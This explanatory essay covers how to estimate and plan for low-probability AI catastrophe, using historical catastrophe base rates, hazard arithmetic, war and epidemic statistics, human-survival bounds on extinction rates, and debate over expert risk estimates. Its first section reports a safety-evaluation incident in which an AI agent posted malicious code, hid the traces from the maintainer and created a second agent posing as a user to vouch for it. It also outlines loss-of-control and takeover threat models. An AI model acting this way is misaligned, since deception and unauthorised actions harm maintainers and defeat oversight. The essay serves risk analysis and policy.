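# Rare Catastrophes, Timescales and the Response to Low-Probability AI Risk

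## What "low-probability" and "near-term" mean for a catastrophe

Researchers and governments count artificial intelligence (AI), along with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, among the technologies that could cause a global catastrophe. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so officials deciding whether to spend money on preventing one have no past cases to count. They rely on estimates of how often disasters of that size have struck before, how soon dangerous AI systems could exist, and how likely such systems are to do great harm. These estimates differ enormously. Some AI researchers think the danger is negligible, while others expect it within a few years.

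A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population (more than 800 million people) within about five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups the ways AI could do catastrophic harm by their cause. One is misuse, in which people set out to do harm and AI makes it easier. For example, a single person with a capable model might design a pathogen that once required a team of experts. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developers never meant to give it and works against the people who try to stop it. Small cases of this exist. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, described in a lecture. During a safety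 evaluation, an agent running on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, posted malicious code on a public site, hid the traces from the software's maintainer, and created a second agent that posed as a user to vouch for the request. Catastrophe could also come from the failure of systems that depend on AI, even if nobody attacks them and no AI escapes control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that minor faults in complex, tightly coupled systems such as global supply chains can interact and bring down the whole system.

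Writers on these risks use very different thresholds for "catastrophic". Grey and Segerie also use 10% of the world's population, but they count people affected rather than killed, so mass unemployment could qualify. Chin's examples are several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks over five years. The top level of their scale began at, for example, 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

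These thresholds differ greatly in severity. One million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, roughly 1/800 of the 10% threshold, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion in 2005. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels on their scale may not match. A permanent authoritarian regime, they say, might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Their experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but one very expensive cyberattack would meet that definition, so these are not estimates of the chance that 800 million people die. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated that events killing 1% of humanity within a decade have been about ten times as frequent as events killing 10%.

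### Unlikely or far off

"Remote" is also ambiguous. It can describe a risk that will probably never happen or one that will not happen soon. British intelligence analysts use the word only for probability. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, their official yardstick defines a "remote chance" as a probability between 0 and 5%, regardless of when the event might happen. In ordinary speech, people often blur the two meanings, and a minister who hears that an AI catastrophe is a remote risk may conclude that action can wait.

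Whether waiting makes sense depends on which meaning applies. A new pandemic is fairly likely and may be near. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) lists one among the most significant risks the UK faces, and the government keeps stockpiles and expert response teams ready at all times. A great earthquake in a city that suffers one every 500 years or so is unlikely in any given decade but could come tomorrow. The usual response is a building code, which adds a little to the cost of each new building and protects people whenever the earthquake comes. An asteroid on a known course to hit the Earth in several decades would be close to certain but far off, and it would call for a long engineering programme that starts early. Overpopulation on Mars is both unlikely and far off, so governments can leave it alone.

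A government department that plans five years ahead must decide whether an AI catastrophe belongs in its present plan or can wait for a later one. The UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025), from the agency responsible for public health protection in England, covers threats over the next five years. The Cabinet Office, which produces the UK's national register of risks, lengthened its horizon for non-malicious risks to five years because it judged that it could assess them with confidence over that time. It kept a two-year horizon for malicious risks. Under that division, it would assess the deliberate release of an AI-designed pathogen over two years and an accidental loss of control over five. A gradual loss of control, which Chin distinguishes from a sudden one, would be hard to place in any window because it might have no clear date.

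### Converting a probability from one period to another

The department's analysts will need to compare figures that cover a year, a decade and a century. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, per year or per case. The annual hazard, λ, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The horizon, T, is the period that a stated probability covers, such as "by 2030". An analyst who uses a base rate as the hazard for future years assumes that the future will resemble the past.

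If the hazard is small and stays the same every year, the chance of at least one event within the horizon is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

The formula comes from the chance that no event occurs. With a hazard of 0.2% a year, the world has a 99.8% chance of getting through one year without an event, a 0.998² chance of getting through two, and a 0.998^T chance of getting through T years. For small hazards, this is very nearly e^(−λT), and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one event. The Cabinet Office defines likelihood the same way in *Risk assessment methodology*, as the chance that a scenario occurs at least once in the assessment period.

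Steinhardt estimates that events that kill 10% of humanity have a hazard of 0.2% a year, from all causes together. Over the department's five years, λT is 0.002 × 5 = 0.01, so P is about 1%. P rises to about 5% over 25 years (λT = 0.05) and about 18% over a century (λT = 0.2). Emergency planners make the same conversions for natural hazards. *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a table from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), lists a "500-year event", which also has a hazard of 0.2% a year, at 5% over 25 years and 18% over 100.

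Multiplying the annual probability by the number of years is a good approximation while the result stays small, and Steinhardt uses it for the 25-year figure. For a 500-year event, it gives 20% over a century, when the true chance is 18%, and 100% over 500 years, when the true chance is 63%.

The same hazard can get a different official label depending on the horizon. This one has a 1% chance of happening within five years, which is a "remote chance" on the British yardstick. Over a century the chance is 18%, which falls in the 5–25% band labelled "highly unlikely".

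### Why a century figure cannot settle the matter

All this arithmetic assumes a constant hazard, which seismologists have reason to question even for earthquakes. The US Geological Survey traditionally used models based only on the average interval between earthquakes, so the probability is the same however long ago the last one struck. USGS's *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps* compares these with "renewal" models, in which the probability changes with the time since the last earthquake. The agency still considers constant-hazard models a reasonable basis for building codes.

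A constant hazard is much harder to defend for AI. The hazard was nil in 1950, when no AI system capable of causing a catastrophe existed. It may rise as AI systems gain new abilities and spread into weapons, laboratories and power grids, and it may fall if developers learn to make such systems safe. When the hazard varies, the λT in the formula becomes the sum of the hazards of all the years up to the horizon, and P depends only on that sum. A probability for a whole century therefore determines the total hazard but not how it is spread over the years.

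Suppose the department's advisers agree on a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe within a hundred years. The yearly hazards must then add up to about 0.051. The table compares three of the many ways they could do so, using the five likelihood scores from the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, where 1 means below 0.2% and 5 means above 25%.

| When the danger comes | Annual hazard | Chance within the five-year plan | Likelihood score |
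|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the century | 0.05% throughout | 0.26% | 2 |
| Almost wholly in the next five years | About 1%, then almost nothing | 5% | Border of 3 and 4 |
| Almost wholly in five years around 2075 | Almost nothing, then about 1% | Close to zero | 1 |

The chance of a catastrophe within the department's five-year plan is about twenty times higher in the second row than in the first, though every row fits the statement "5% this century". An adviser who gives the minister only the century figure leaves out whether the risk is near-term. The department has to ask for the probability over those five years, or for the hazard year by year.

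The department may need to act now even if the score for the present plan is near zero. It depends on lead time, which is how long a protective measure takes from decision to effect. If the danger arrives around 2075, a defence that takes ten years to build can be left to one of several later plans, but work on one that takes fifty needs to start now.

### Mars and the asteroid

AI researchers have argued over both meanings of "remote" for more than a decade. In an interview that Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) dates to February 2015, a journalist asked Andrew Ng about warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared work on the problem to work on overpopulation on Mars. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands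 of years, but he did not know how to work productively on a problem that far off. He pointed out that translation programs had taken in nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Fortune (2016) reported that Ng repeated the Mars comparison at a conference a year later and said he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

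Later in 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed AI researchers about when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive. Of those surveyed, 67.5% expected it to be more than 25 years away, which Etzioni called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey himself but was still worried. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also warned about confident claims that a technology is far off. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine",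 and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

Russell took up the Mars comparison in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, where he asks what people would do about a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. They would not wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long it would take. When to start depends on both the date of the danger and the time a defence takes. If it takes 30 years, work must begin by 2039, and someone writing a five-year plan in 2026 could leave it to a later plan. If it takes 45 years, work should have begun in 2024, two years before that plan was written.

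Russell also objects that the Mars comparison makes the risk seem improbable as well as distant. It seems extremely unlikely that anyone would try to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. A listener can come away believing that the risk is improbable when Ng had argued only that it was far off. Russell's asteroid comparison has weaknesses too, because the asteroid is on a known course with a known date and engineers know what they would have to deflect, while nothing about an AI catastrophe is that certain. The comparison refutes the idea that a distant danger can always wait, but it is a weaker answer to Ng's complaint that nobody could do useful work on the problem so early.

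Ng later told a US Senate forum, in 2023, that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, and in September 2026 he called such warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Spread evenly over the century, that is a chance of about one in a billion a year.

Many people who work on AI now reject the premise that the probability is low. The same month, a departing Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years above 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member speaking for himself, said in November that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover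 risk next year at about 10%*). A takeover need not end in extinction, or even in a catastrophe by the 10% threshold, so his number and Ng's measure different events, but their annual probabilities still differ by a factor of about a hundred million. Christiano gave no figure for the department's full five years, but if a 10% annual risk persisted throughout, the chance of a takeover within the plan would be 41%, which is not "remote" in either sense.

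## Getting a base rate from past catastrophes

A department with no AI catastrophes to count can count catastrophes of other kinds. The count shows how often anything has killed a large share of humanity, and so how much AI would add to the existing risk if a given estimate were right. The figure of 0.2% a year for events that kill 10% of humanity comes from such a count in Steinhardt's *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*.

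Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He left out technological disasters because they had killed far fewer people, and genocides because many took place within wars already on the list. This produced 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters.

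A stricter set contains only events that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity. There are 17, and Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same study, lists them all. The Black Death killed 27.2% of the world's population between 1346 and 1353, and the Plague of Justinian killed 14.9% in the 540s. Next come the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China (4.6%), the Second World War (3.1%) and the Spanish flu (2.2%). The other twelve killed between 1% and 1.7%. All 17 were famines, epidemics or wars. (The text gives five wars and four epidemics, but the table has four wars and five epidemics.)

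Many of these disasters had several causes. Famines in Europe had weakened the population before the Black Death arrived, and a changing climate in Asia may have driven infected rodents towards cities. Political unrest and bad government turned some poor harvests into mass starvation. Steinhardt concludes that governments should work on these underlying conditions as well as on the immediate causes.

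### How much eleven events can show

Eleven of the 17 events happened after 1500: six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars. Eleven events in about 525 years is a rate of 2.1% a year, which Steinhardt rounds to 2%.

Because eleven is a small count, the estimated rate is quite uncertain. If such events occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. An expected number of 5.5 would produce eleven or more events only 2.5% of the time, and an expected number of 19.7 would produce eleven or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 525 years gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 3.8% a year. Over the department's five years, the chance of an event that kills 1% of humanity is then about 10%, with a range of 5% to 17%.

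The true uncertainty is wider, because the events were not all independent. Two of the famines struck India within a few years of each other in the 1780s, and the Spanish flu broke out during the First World War. The estimate also depends on the starting date. The list has only five events between the years 1 and 1500, or 0.33% a year, so starting in the year 1 would lower the estimate from 2.1% a year to 0.8%.

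Steinhardt suspects that much of the increase comes from better records. The number of events jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every kind of disaster, including famines, which should have become rarer as farming improved. Missing records are a less convincing explanation for the largest wars. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, accept that historians have no sources for wars in the Americas before Europeans arrived, but find it implausible that a war with one or two million dead in Europe, Asia or Africa went unreported. A war that killed 1% of humanity in the sixth century would have killed even more, about 2.6 million people, so some of the increase may be real.

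Old death tolls can also be too high. The usual estimate of 13 million deaths in the An Lushan rebellion comes from a fall in the number of people on Chinese tax registers, but Cirillo and Taleb point out that the rebellion may have left fewer officials to register people. They say the true toll could be ten times smaller. The rebellion would then drop from third place on Steinhardt's list to well below the 1% threshold.

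### The rate for events that kill 10%

Only the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian killed more than 10% of humanity, and both came before 1500. The 0.2% a year therefore comes from a trend rather than a direct count. Steinhardt plotted the events that killed at least 1% of humanity and found that their frequency fell roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the share killed. If events that kill at least 1% occur at a rate of 2% a year, this trend gives a rate of 0.2% a year for those that kill at least 10%.

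A direct count gives a lower number. Two events in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year, with a Poisson interval of 0.01% to 0.36%. Over five years, that is a chance of about 0.5%, with an interval of 0.06% to 1.8%. Even two is a generous count if the deaths must occur within about five years. The Plague of Justinian lasted eight years, and if its deaths were spread evenly, about 9% of the population died in any five-year period.

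The fitted line predicts that events killing 0.1% of humanity should happen in 20% of years, but Steinhardt found them in only 8%. He suggests that many smaller disasters went unrecorded, or that the sizes follow a log-normal curve, which bends steadily downwards, rather than the straight 1/r line. If the log-normal curve is right, extending a straight line from 1% to 10% overstates the frequency of the largest disasters. There is little sign of that in the table of 17 events, since the 1/r rule predicts that 1.7 of them should exceed 10%, and two did.

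### Why averages from short records mislead

Disasters that follow a 1/r line have a heavy tail, meaning that the few largest events account for much of the total harm. Suppose that events killing more than a share r of humanity happen c/r times a year. If the rate is 2% a year for r = 1%, then c is 0.0002. The expected share of humanity killed each year by events between sizes a and 10a is the integral of r × (c/r²) over that range, which is c × ln 10, or about 0.046%. This doesn't depend on a, so every tenfold band contributes the same amount, because events in each band are a tenth as frequent as those in the band below but ten times as deadly. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, that is nearly 4 million deaths a year on average from events that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity, and nearly 4 million more from events that kill between 10% and 100%.

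An official who averages deaths over the past 80 years will probably miss the higher band entirely, because at 0.2% a year there is an 85% chance that 80 years pass without an event of that size. The average then looks stable and reassuring for decades, even though it omits half of the expected deaths in these two bands and a single event would raise it sharply.

Some distributions have even heavier tails. If the frequency of events that kill more than r people falls as r to the power −a, the expected deaths in each tenfold band of event size are 10^(1−a) times those in the band below. Small events therefore cause most of the deaths when a is above 1, but when a is below 1, each band contributes more than the one below it, and the average death toll would be infinite if nothing limited the size of an event. Studies of wars and of epidemics have both found values of a below 1.

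### Wars and the peace since 1945

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests a model that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s. In it, wars break out at random at a constant rate, and their sizes follow a power law, the kind of heavy-tailed curve just described. The data cover the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes fitted a power law with a density exponent of 1.53, which makes a equal to 0.53. The model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as large as the Second World War, or roughly 3% over a five-year plan.

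Cirillo and Taleb went back much further, to 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed more than 3,000 people, civilians included. Their tail was so heavy (a was about 0.67) that the average death toll appeared to be infinite. It cannot be, since a war can kill at most everyone alive. They dealt with this by transforming the data. With L as the smallest conflict considered and H as the world's population, they replaced each death toll Y with

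φ(Y) = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L))

The transformation barely changes the number for any war in the historical record, but it would give an infinite value to a war that killed everybody. They fitted a standard heavy-tailed curve to the transformed numbers, then converted the result back to estimate a true average that allows for wars larger than any so far. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths and the estimated true average was 36.9 million. At other thresholds, the estimated true average was 1.85 to 2.88 times the recorded one. When they removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, the tail stayed heavy enough to make the average look infinite in more than 99% of trials.

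No event since 1945 has appeared on Steinhardt's stricter list. If the probability were a constant 2.1% a year, there would be about a one in five chance of going 80 years without an event, so the gap is weak evidence that the world has become safer. His larger list shows a clearer change for famines, with nine in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second. If famines had been equally likely in both halves, the chance of a drop that large would be about 1%. Wars fell from five to one, and the same calculation gives about 11%. Both calculations overstate the evidence for a change, because the people who chose to split the century at 1950 already knew that the first half had been terrible.

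Clauset used simulated histories to test whether the post-war peace could be due to chance. He kept the 95 dates on which wars began, gave each war a size drawn at random from the recorded sizes, and looked for periods as quiet as the one after 1940, when only five wars in 64 years passed 26,625 battle deaths. Such a period appeared in 62% of the simulated histories, and a stretch as violent as 1914–1939, with ten large wars in about 26 years, appeared in 11%. If large wars continue at their post-war rate, according to Clauset, the peace will need to last about another hundred years before it can be statistically distinguished from chance. Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar view by measuring the gaps between wars. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied so much that several quiet decades are unremarkable.

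Other statisticians do find a change. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, in *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), used the same collection of wars but modelled the whole range of battle deaths instead of concentrating on the largest wars, and found a change most likely in 1950. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also puts the most likely change in 1950, with 1939 and 1965 as strong alternatives. Fagan, Knight and colleagues, in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, as well as in the 1830s and 1994. Changes before and after the world wars are consistent with a lasting peace since 1950, but also with forty exceptionally violent years followed by a return to normal.

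The two groups disagree less than it seems. A method that uses all 95 wars can detect that typical wars have become smaller, while a test restricted to the two dozen largest has little statistical power. Clauset concedes this and says his results rule out only a dramatic shift. Evidence about typical wars is of limited help to a department worried about the very largest events, and it would be unwise to cut the estimated hazard much because of the peace so far.

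Population growth also complicates the comparison. The Second World War killed about 70 million people, which was 3.1% of humanity then and would be less than 0.9% now. Dividing deaths by world population makes older wars look worse, so war almost always appears to have become less deadly over time. Clauset does not make this adjustment because he sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. If he is right, the percentages on Steinhardt's list overstate the share of today's population that a repeat of an ancient war would kill.

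A war that killed 10% of humanity today would be more than eleven times as deadly as the Second World War. Under Clauset's power law, a war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare, which would mean one about every 550 years. This estimate is close to Steinhardt's rate for all causes together, but it comes from extending the curve far past the largest war in the data.

### Epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped at 1945, and left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, so that the sizes would reflect how diseases spread without modern medicine. They measured each epidemic's intensity, meaning its deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Above a low threshold, intensity followed a heavy-tailed curve with *a* = 0.71. The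 curve's shape held steady over the centuries, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold.

If the distribution of epidemic intensity stays fixed while the number of epidemics varies, the hazard differs from period to period. An epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu was a once-in-91-years event around 1918, but a once-in-400-years event at the rate of new epidemics between 2000 and 2019, with a range from 332 to 489 years. That gives a chance of about 1.2% over a five-year plan. Marani and colleagues add that environmental change is bringing people into contact with more animal diseases, and that a tripling in the rate of new epidemics would shorten the 400 years to 127. The journal published a correction to the paper in March 2023 (*Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023)), so planners should check these figures against it before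 relying on them.

The table sets the tails side by side. The last column follows from the 10^(1−a) rule.

| Data | What is measured | a | Expected harm in each tenfold band, compared with the band below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's fast disasters | Share of humanity killed | 1 | The same |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 | Deaths per year as a share of humanity | 0.71 | About 2 times |
| Conflicts since the year 1 | All deaths | 0.67 | About 2 times |
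| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Battle deaths | 0.53 | About 3 times |

Steinhardt's 1/r line has the lightest tail of the four curves. Under the other three, even more of the expected harm comes from disasters larger than any on record, up to the size at which the curve stops holding.

### What human survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time humans have survived to estimate how high the annual chance of extinction from natural causes could be. This method accounts for every natural danger, including those nobody has thought of, which a list of known dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes might miss.

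Let μ be the annual chance that humanity goes extinct from natural causes. If μ is constant, the chance that humanity lasts at least t years is e^(−μt), by the same reasoning as the hazard formula for catastrophes. Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If μ had been 1 in 100 million, humanity would almost certainly have survived that long. If it had been 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been e^(−20), or about two in a billion.

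Snyder-Beattie and colleagues bound the annual rate of natural extinction, μ, by choosing how improbable a survival record they are willing to accept. If they reject any rate that gives humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, the highest rate they accept satisfies e^(−μt) = 10⁻⁶, so μt = 13.8 and μ = 0.000069. The annual chance of natural extinction is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. With a cut-off of one in ten, μt = 2.3 and the bound is 1 in 87,000, which they hold with modest confidence. Counting humanity's survival from an earlier date lowers both bounds.

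| Start of the record | Years survived | Bound at one in ten | Bound at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

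The cut-offs are likelihoods, so they measure how badly a rate fits the evidence, not the probability that the rate is true. Someone with very strong independent reasons to believe in a high rate could still believe in it at the one-in-ten cut-off, but would need extraordinary reasons at one in a million. The calculation also doesn't require the hazard to have been constant, because it bounds the average hazard over the whole period.

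### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Humans could not have found a record of their own extinction, however likely it was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in a 2010 paper in *Risk Analysis* that this selection effect leads people to underestimate the risk of extinction. They called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

A simple example shows how large the distortion could be. A huge disaster strikes 50 of 100 planets with early humans, and people survive to study geology on only 5 of those 50. Scientists on those 5 planets and the 50 that escaped then look for traces of the disaster, and find them on 5 of the 55 planets, or 9%. The true rate was 50%, so a scientist who took the local record at face value would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. The error grows as such disasters leave fewer survivors.

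The anthropic shadow hardly affects estimates for disasters that kill 10% or even 30% of humanity. The Black Death left survivors whose descendants could write its history, so Steinhardt's count misses almost no disasters for this reason. The objection applies mainly to estimates of extinction risk, where it could in principle make 200,000 years of survival worthless as evidence. If a species needs that long to develop science, then any species that calculates its own extinction rate will already have survived for a long time, whether it was safe or extremely lucky.

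Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this would weaken their bound. They supposed that early humans could study their own past only after some further step, such as acquiring language or writing, and recalculated the likelihood of each extinction rate given that humans had taken that step. In their simplest model, the step has the same probability of happening every year. Even if that probability is so low that the step would normally take billions of years, the likelihood rises only from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt). The bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens to about 1 in 12,000, and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

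The effect is small because survivors in a dangerous world would have had to develop science quickly. If humans typically died out within 1,000 years, the few groups that developed science would have done so after about 1,000 years, and they would look back on a short history. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still very hard to reconcile with a high extinction rate.

This reply fails if science could not have come early. In the most extreme model, a species needs a fixed length of time to develop science. If that time is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of survival count as evidence, and the one-in-a-million bound weakens from 1 in 14,000 a year to about 1 in 360. Models with many successive steps give nearly the same result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues needed 16 steps to make an annual extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 fit comfortably with the record. Humans would have had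 less than one chance in a trillion of completing those steps within 10,000 years.

They consider such confidence unrealistic. Art and advanced tools had appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If groups of the same species could differ by more than 100,000 years, the timetable was probably not fixed. The argument is reasonable, but it is about tools and ornaments. The later step to science may have depended on conditions that no group could have hurried, such as a stable climate.

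The better reply uses evidence that does not depend on human survival. People can find fossils of other mammals whether or not those species survived, and even the highest of the usual estimates of their extinction rate is about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike the Earth about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. All of these figures fit well within the bound.

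The eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago is the most difficult case. Steinhardt lists it as possibly reducing the human population by 97%, which would suggest humanity survived by luck. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that this theory is disputed. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time.

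Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the selection effect in another way in 2005. If disasters that destroy whole planets were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed relatively late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives their upper bound as about one in a billion a year and applies it to all natural risks. That application seems too broad, because a plague that killed every human would leave the planet and its age unchanged. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the result only for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would destroy everything.

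### Extending the line to extinction

Steinhardt's line and the survival bound come from unrelated evidence, so a rough calculation can check one against the other, though neither study makes it. On the 1/r line, events that kill 10% of humanity have a 0.2% chance of happening each year. Extending the line by another factor of ten, events that kill everyone would have a 0.02% chance each year, or 1 in 5,000.

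The survival bound rules out an extinction rate as high as 1 in 5,000 a year. At that rate, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−40), or about four in a billion billion, and the simplest correction for selection effects raises it only about fortyfold. The line must therefore bend downwards somewhere between 10% and 100%. At extinction, it must be at least 3 times lower than a straight line would be, and probably at least 17 times lower.

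There are good physical reasons for a bend. A pathogen that kills most of its hosts runs out of people to infect, and famines and wars have tended to spare remote places. But the line comes mostly from the past 500 years, when trade and empires connected much of the world, while the bound comes mostly from a time when small groups lived far apart. Strictly, the calculation shows only that the line cannot have held all the way to extinction for the dangers those groups faced.

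It also doesn't show where the bend begins, and published estimates for the range in between differ greatly. In an abstract for a 2021 conference, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population now has a recurrence time of less than 12,000 years, even if a vaccine becomes available within a year. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a forum post, describes earlier work that fitted 111 types of curve to war deaths since 1816 and found the annual chance of extinction through war to be astronomically low. Results for disasters beyond the data depend heavily on the curve the analyst chooses, so the survival bound is a much safer guide to extinction than any extrapolation. A rate of 0.1% to 0.2% a year remains a fair summary for events that kill 10%, of which there are two cases.

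### Dangers without a long record

Neither the count nor the bound covers dangers that earlier generations never faced. Humanity survived 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI, so that record can't show how safely people can live with them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or declined, and conclude that most of the risk of extinction today probably comes from human activity. They acknowledge that modern conditions can also make an old danger worse, since air travel can carry a new disease further than it could once have spread. The bound still helps to test such claims, because anyone who puts the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern life has made it at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps 870 times.

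The direct record for AI is too short to be useful. If systems capable of causing a catastrophe had existed for five years, with a 45% chance of a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 5% chance that none had occurred. Steinhardt expects AI to raise the rate of catastrophes, but he bases this on what AI resembles, not on his count.

Nuclear weapons have a somewhat longer record. The United States and the Soviet Union both had them from 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. By the same reasoning, if the annual chance of nuclear war had been almost 4%, there would have been about a 5% chance of going that long without one, so the absence of war rules out only very high rates.

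Near misses, such as crises that could have ended in war but didn't, are also evidence about the hazard. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction by blocking out sunlight and destroying harvests. On that assumption and Kennedy's lower estimate, the chance of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound for all natural causes.

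The same odds give a base rate for nuclear war. If one crisis in 77 years had a chance of a third to a half of causing nuclear war, the average risk was between 0.4% and 0.65% a year, without counting any other near miss. If one nuclear war in five would kill 10% of humanity, nuclear war alone adds about 0.1% a year to the risk of a catastrophe on that scale. That is about the same as the rate from directly counting every catastrophe in the past 2,000 years.

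These figures depend almost entirely on Kennedy's estimate of the odds. He made it under great strain, though he knew more about the crisis than almost anyone. The crisis happened only once, and its peaceful outcome is consistent with both a narrow escape and a crisis that leaders had under control. If the true odds of war were 1 in 50, the crisis would contribute less than 0.03% a year to the rate of nuclear war.

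## Choosing what to compare AI with

AI has almost no record, so the department has to use the record of something similar. Insurers do the same when they estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the crash records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. But every driver belongs to many classes (people of that age, people in that city, owners of that model of car), each with its own accident rate, and the data don't show which one to use. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

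Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that car insurance estimates might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurer. The choice of comparison matters much more for AI. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gathered dozens of historical comparisons for superhuman AI. The chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he read and combined them.

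Forecasters start from reference classes, or groups of similar past cases, because doing so has worked in other fields. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that people who start from past cases usually make more realistic estimates than equally skilled people who reason from the details of the case at hand.

### Earlier technologies

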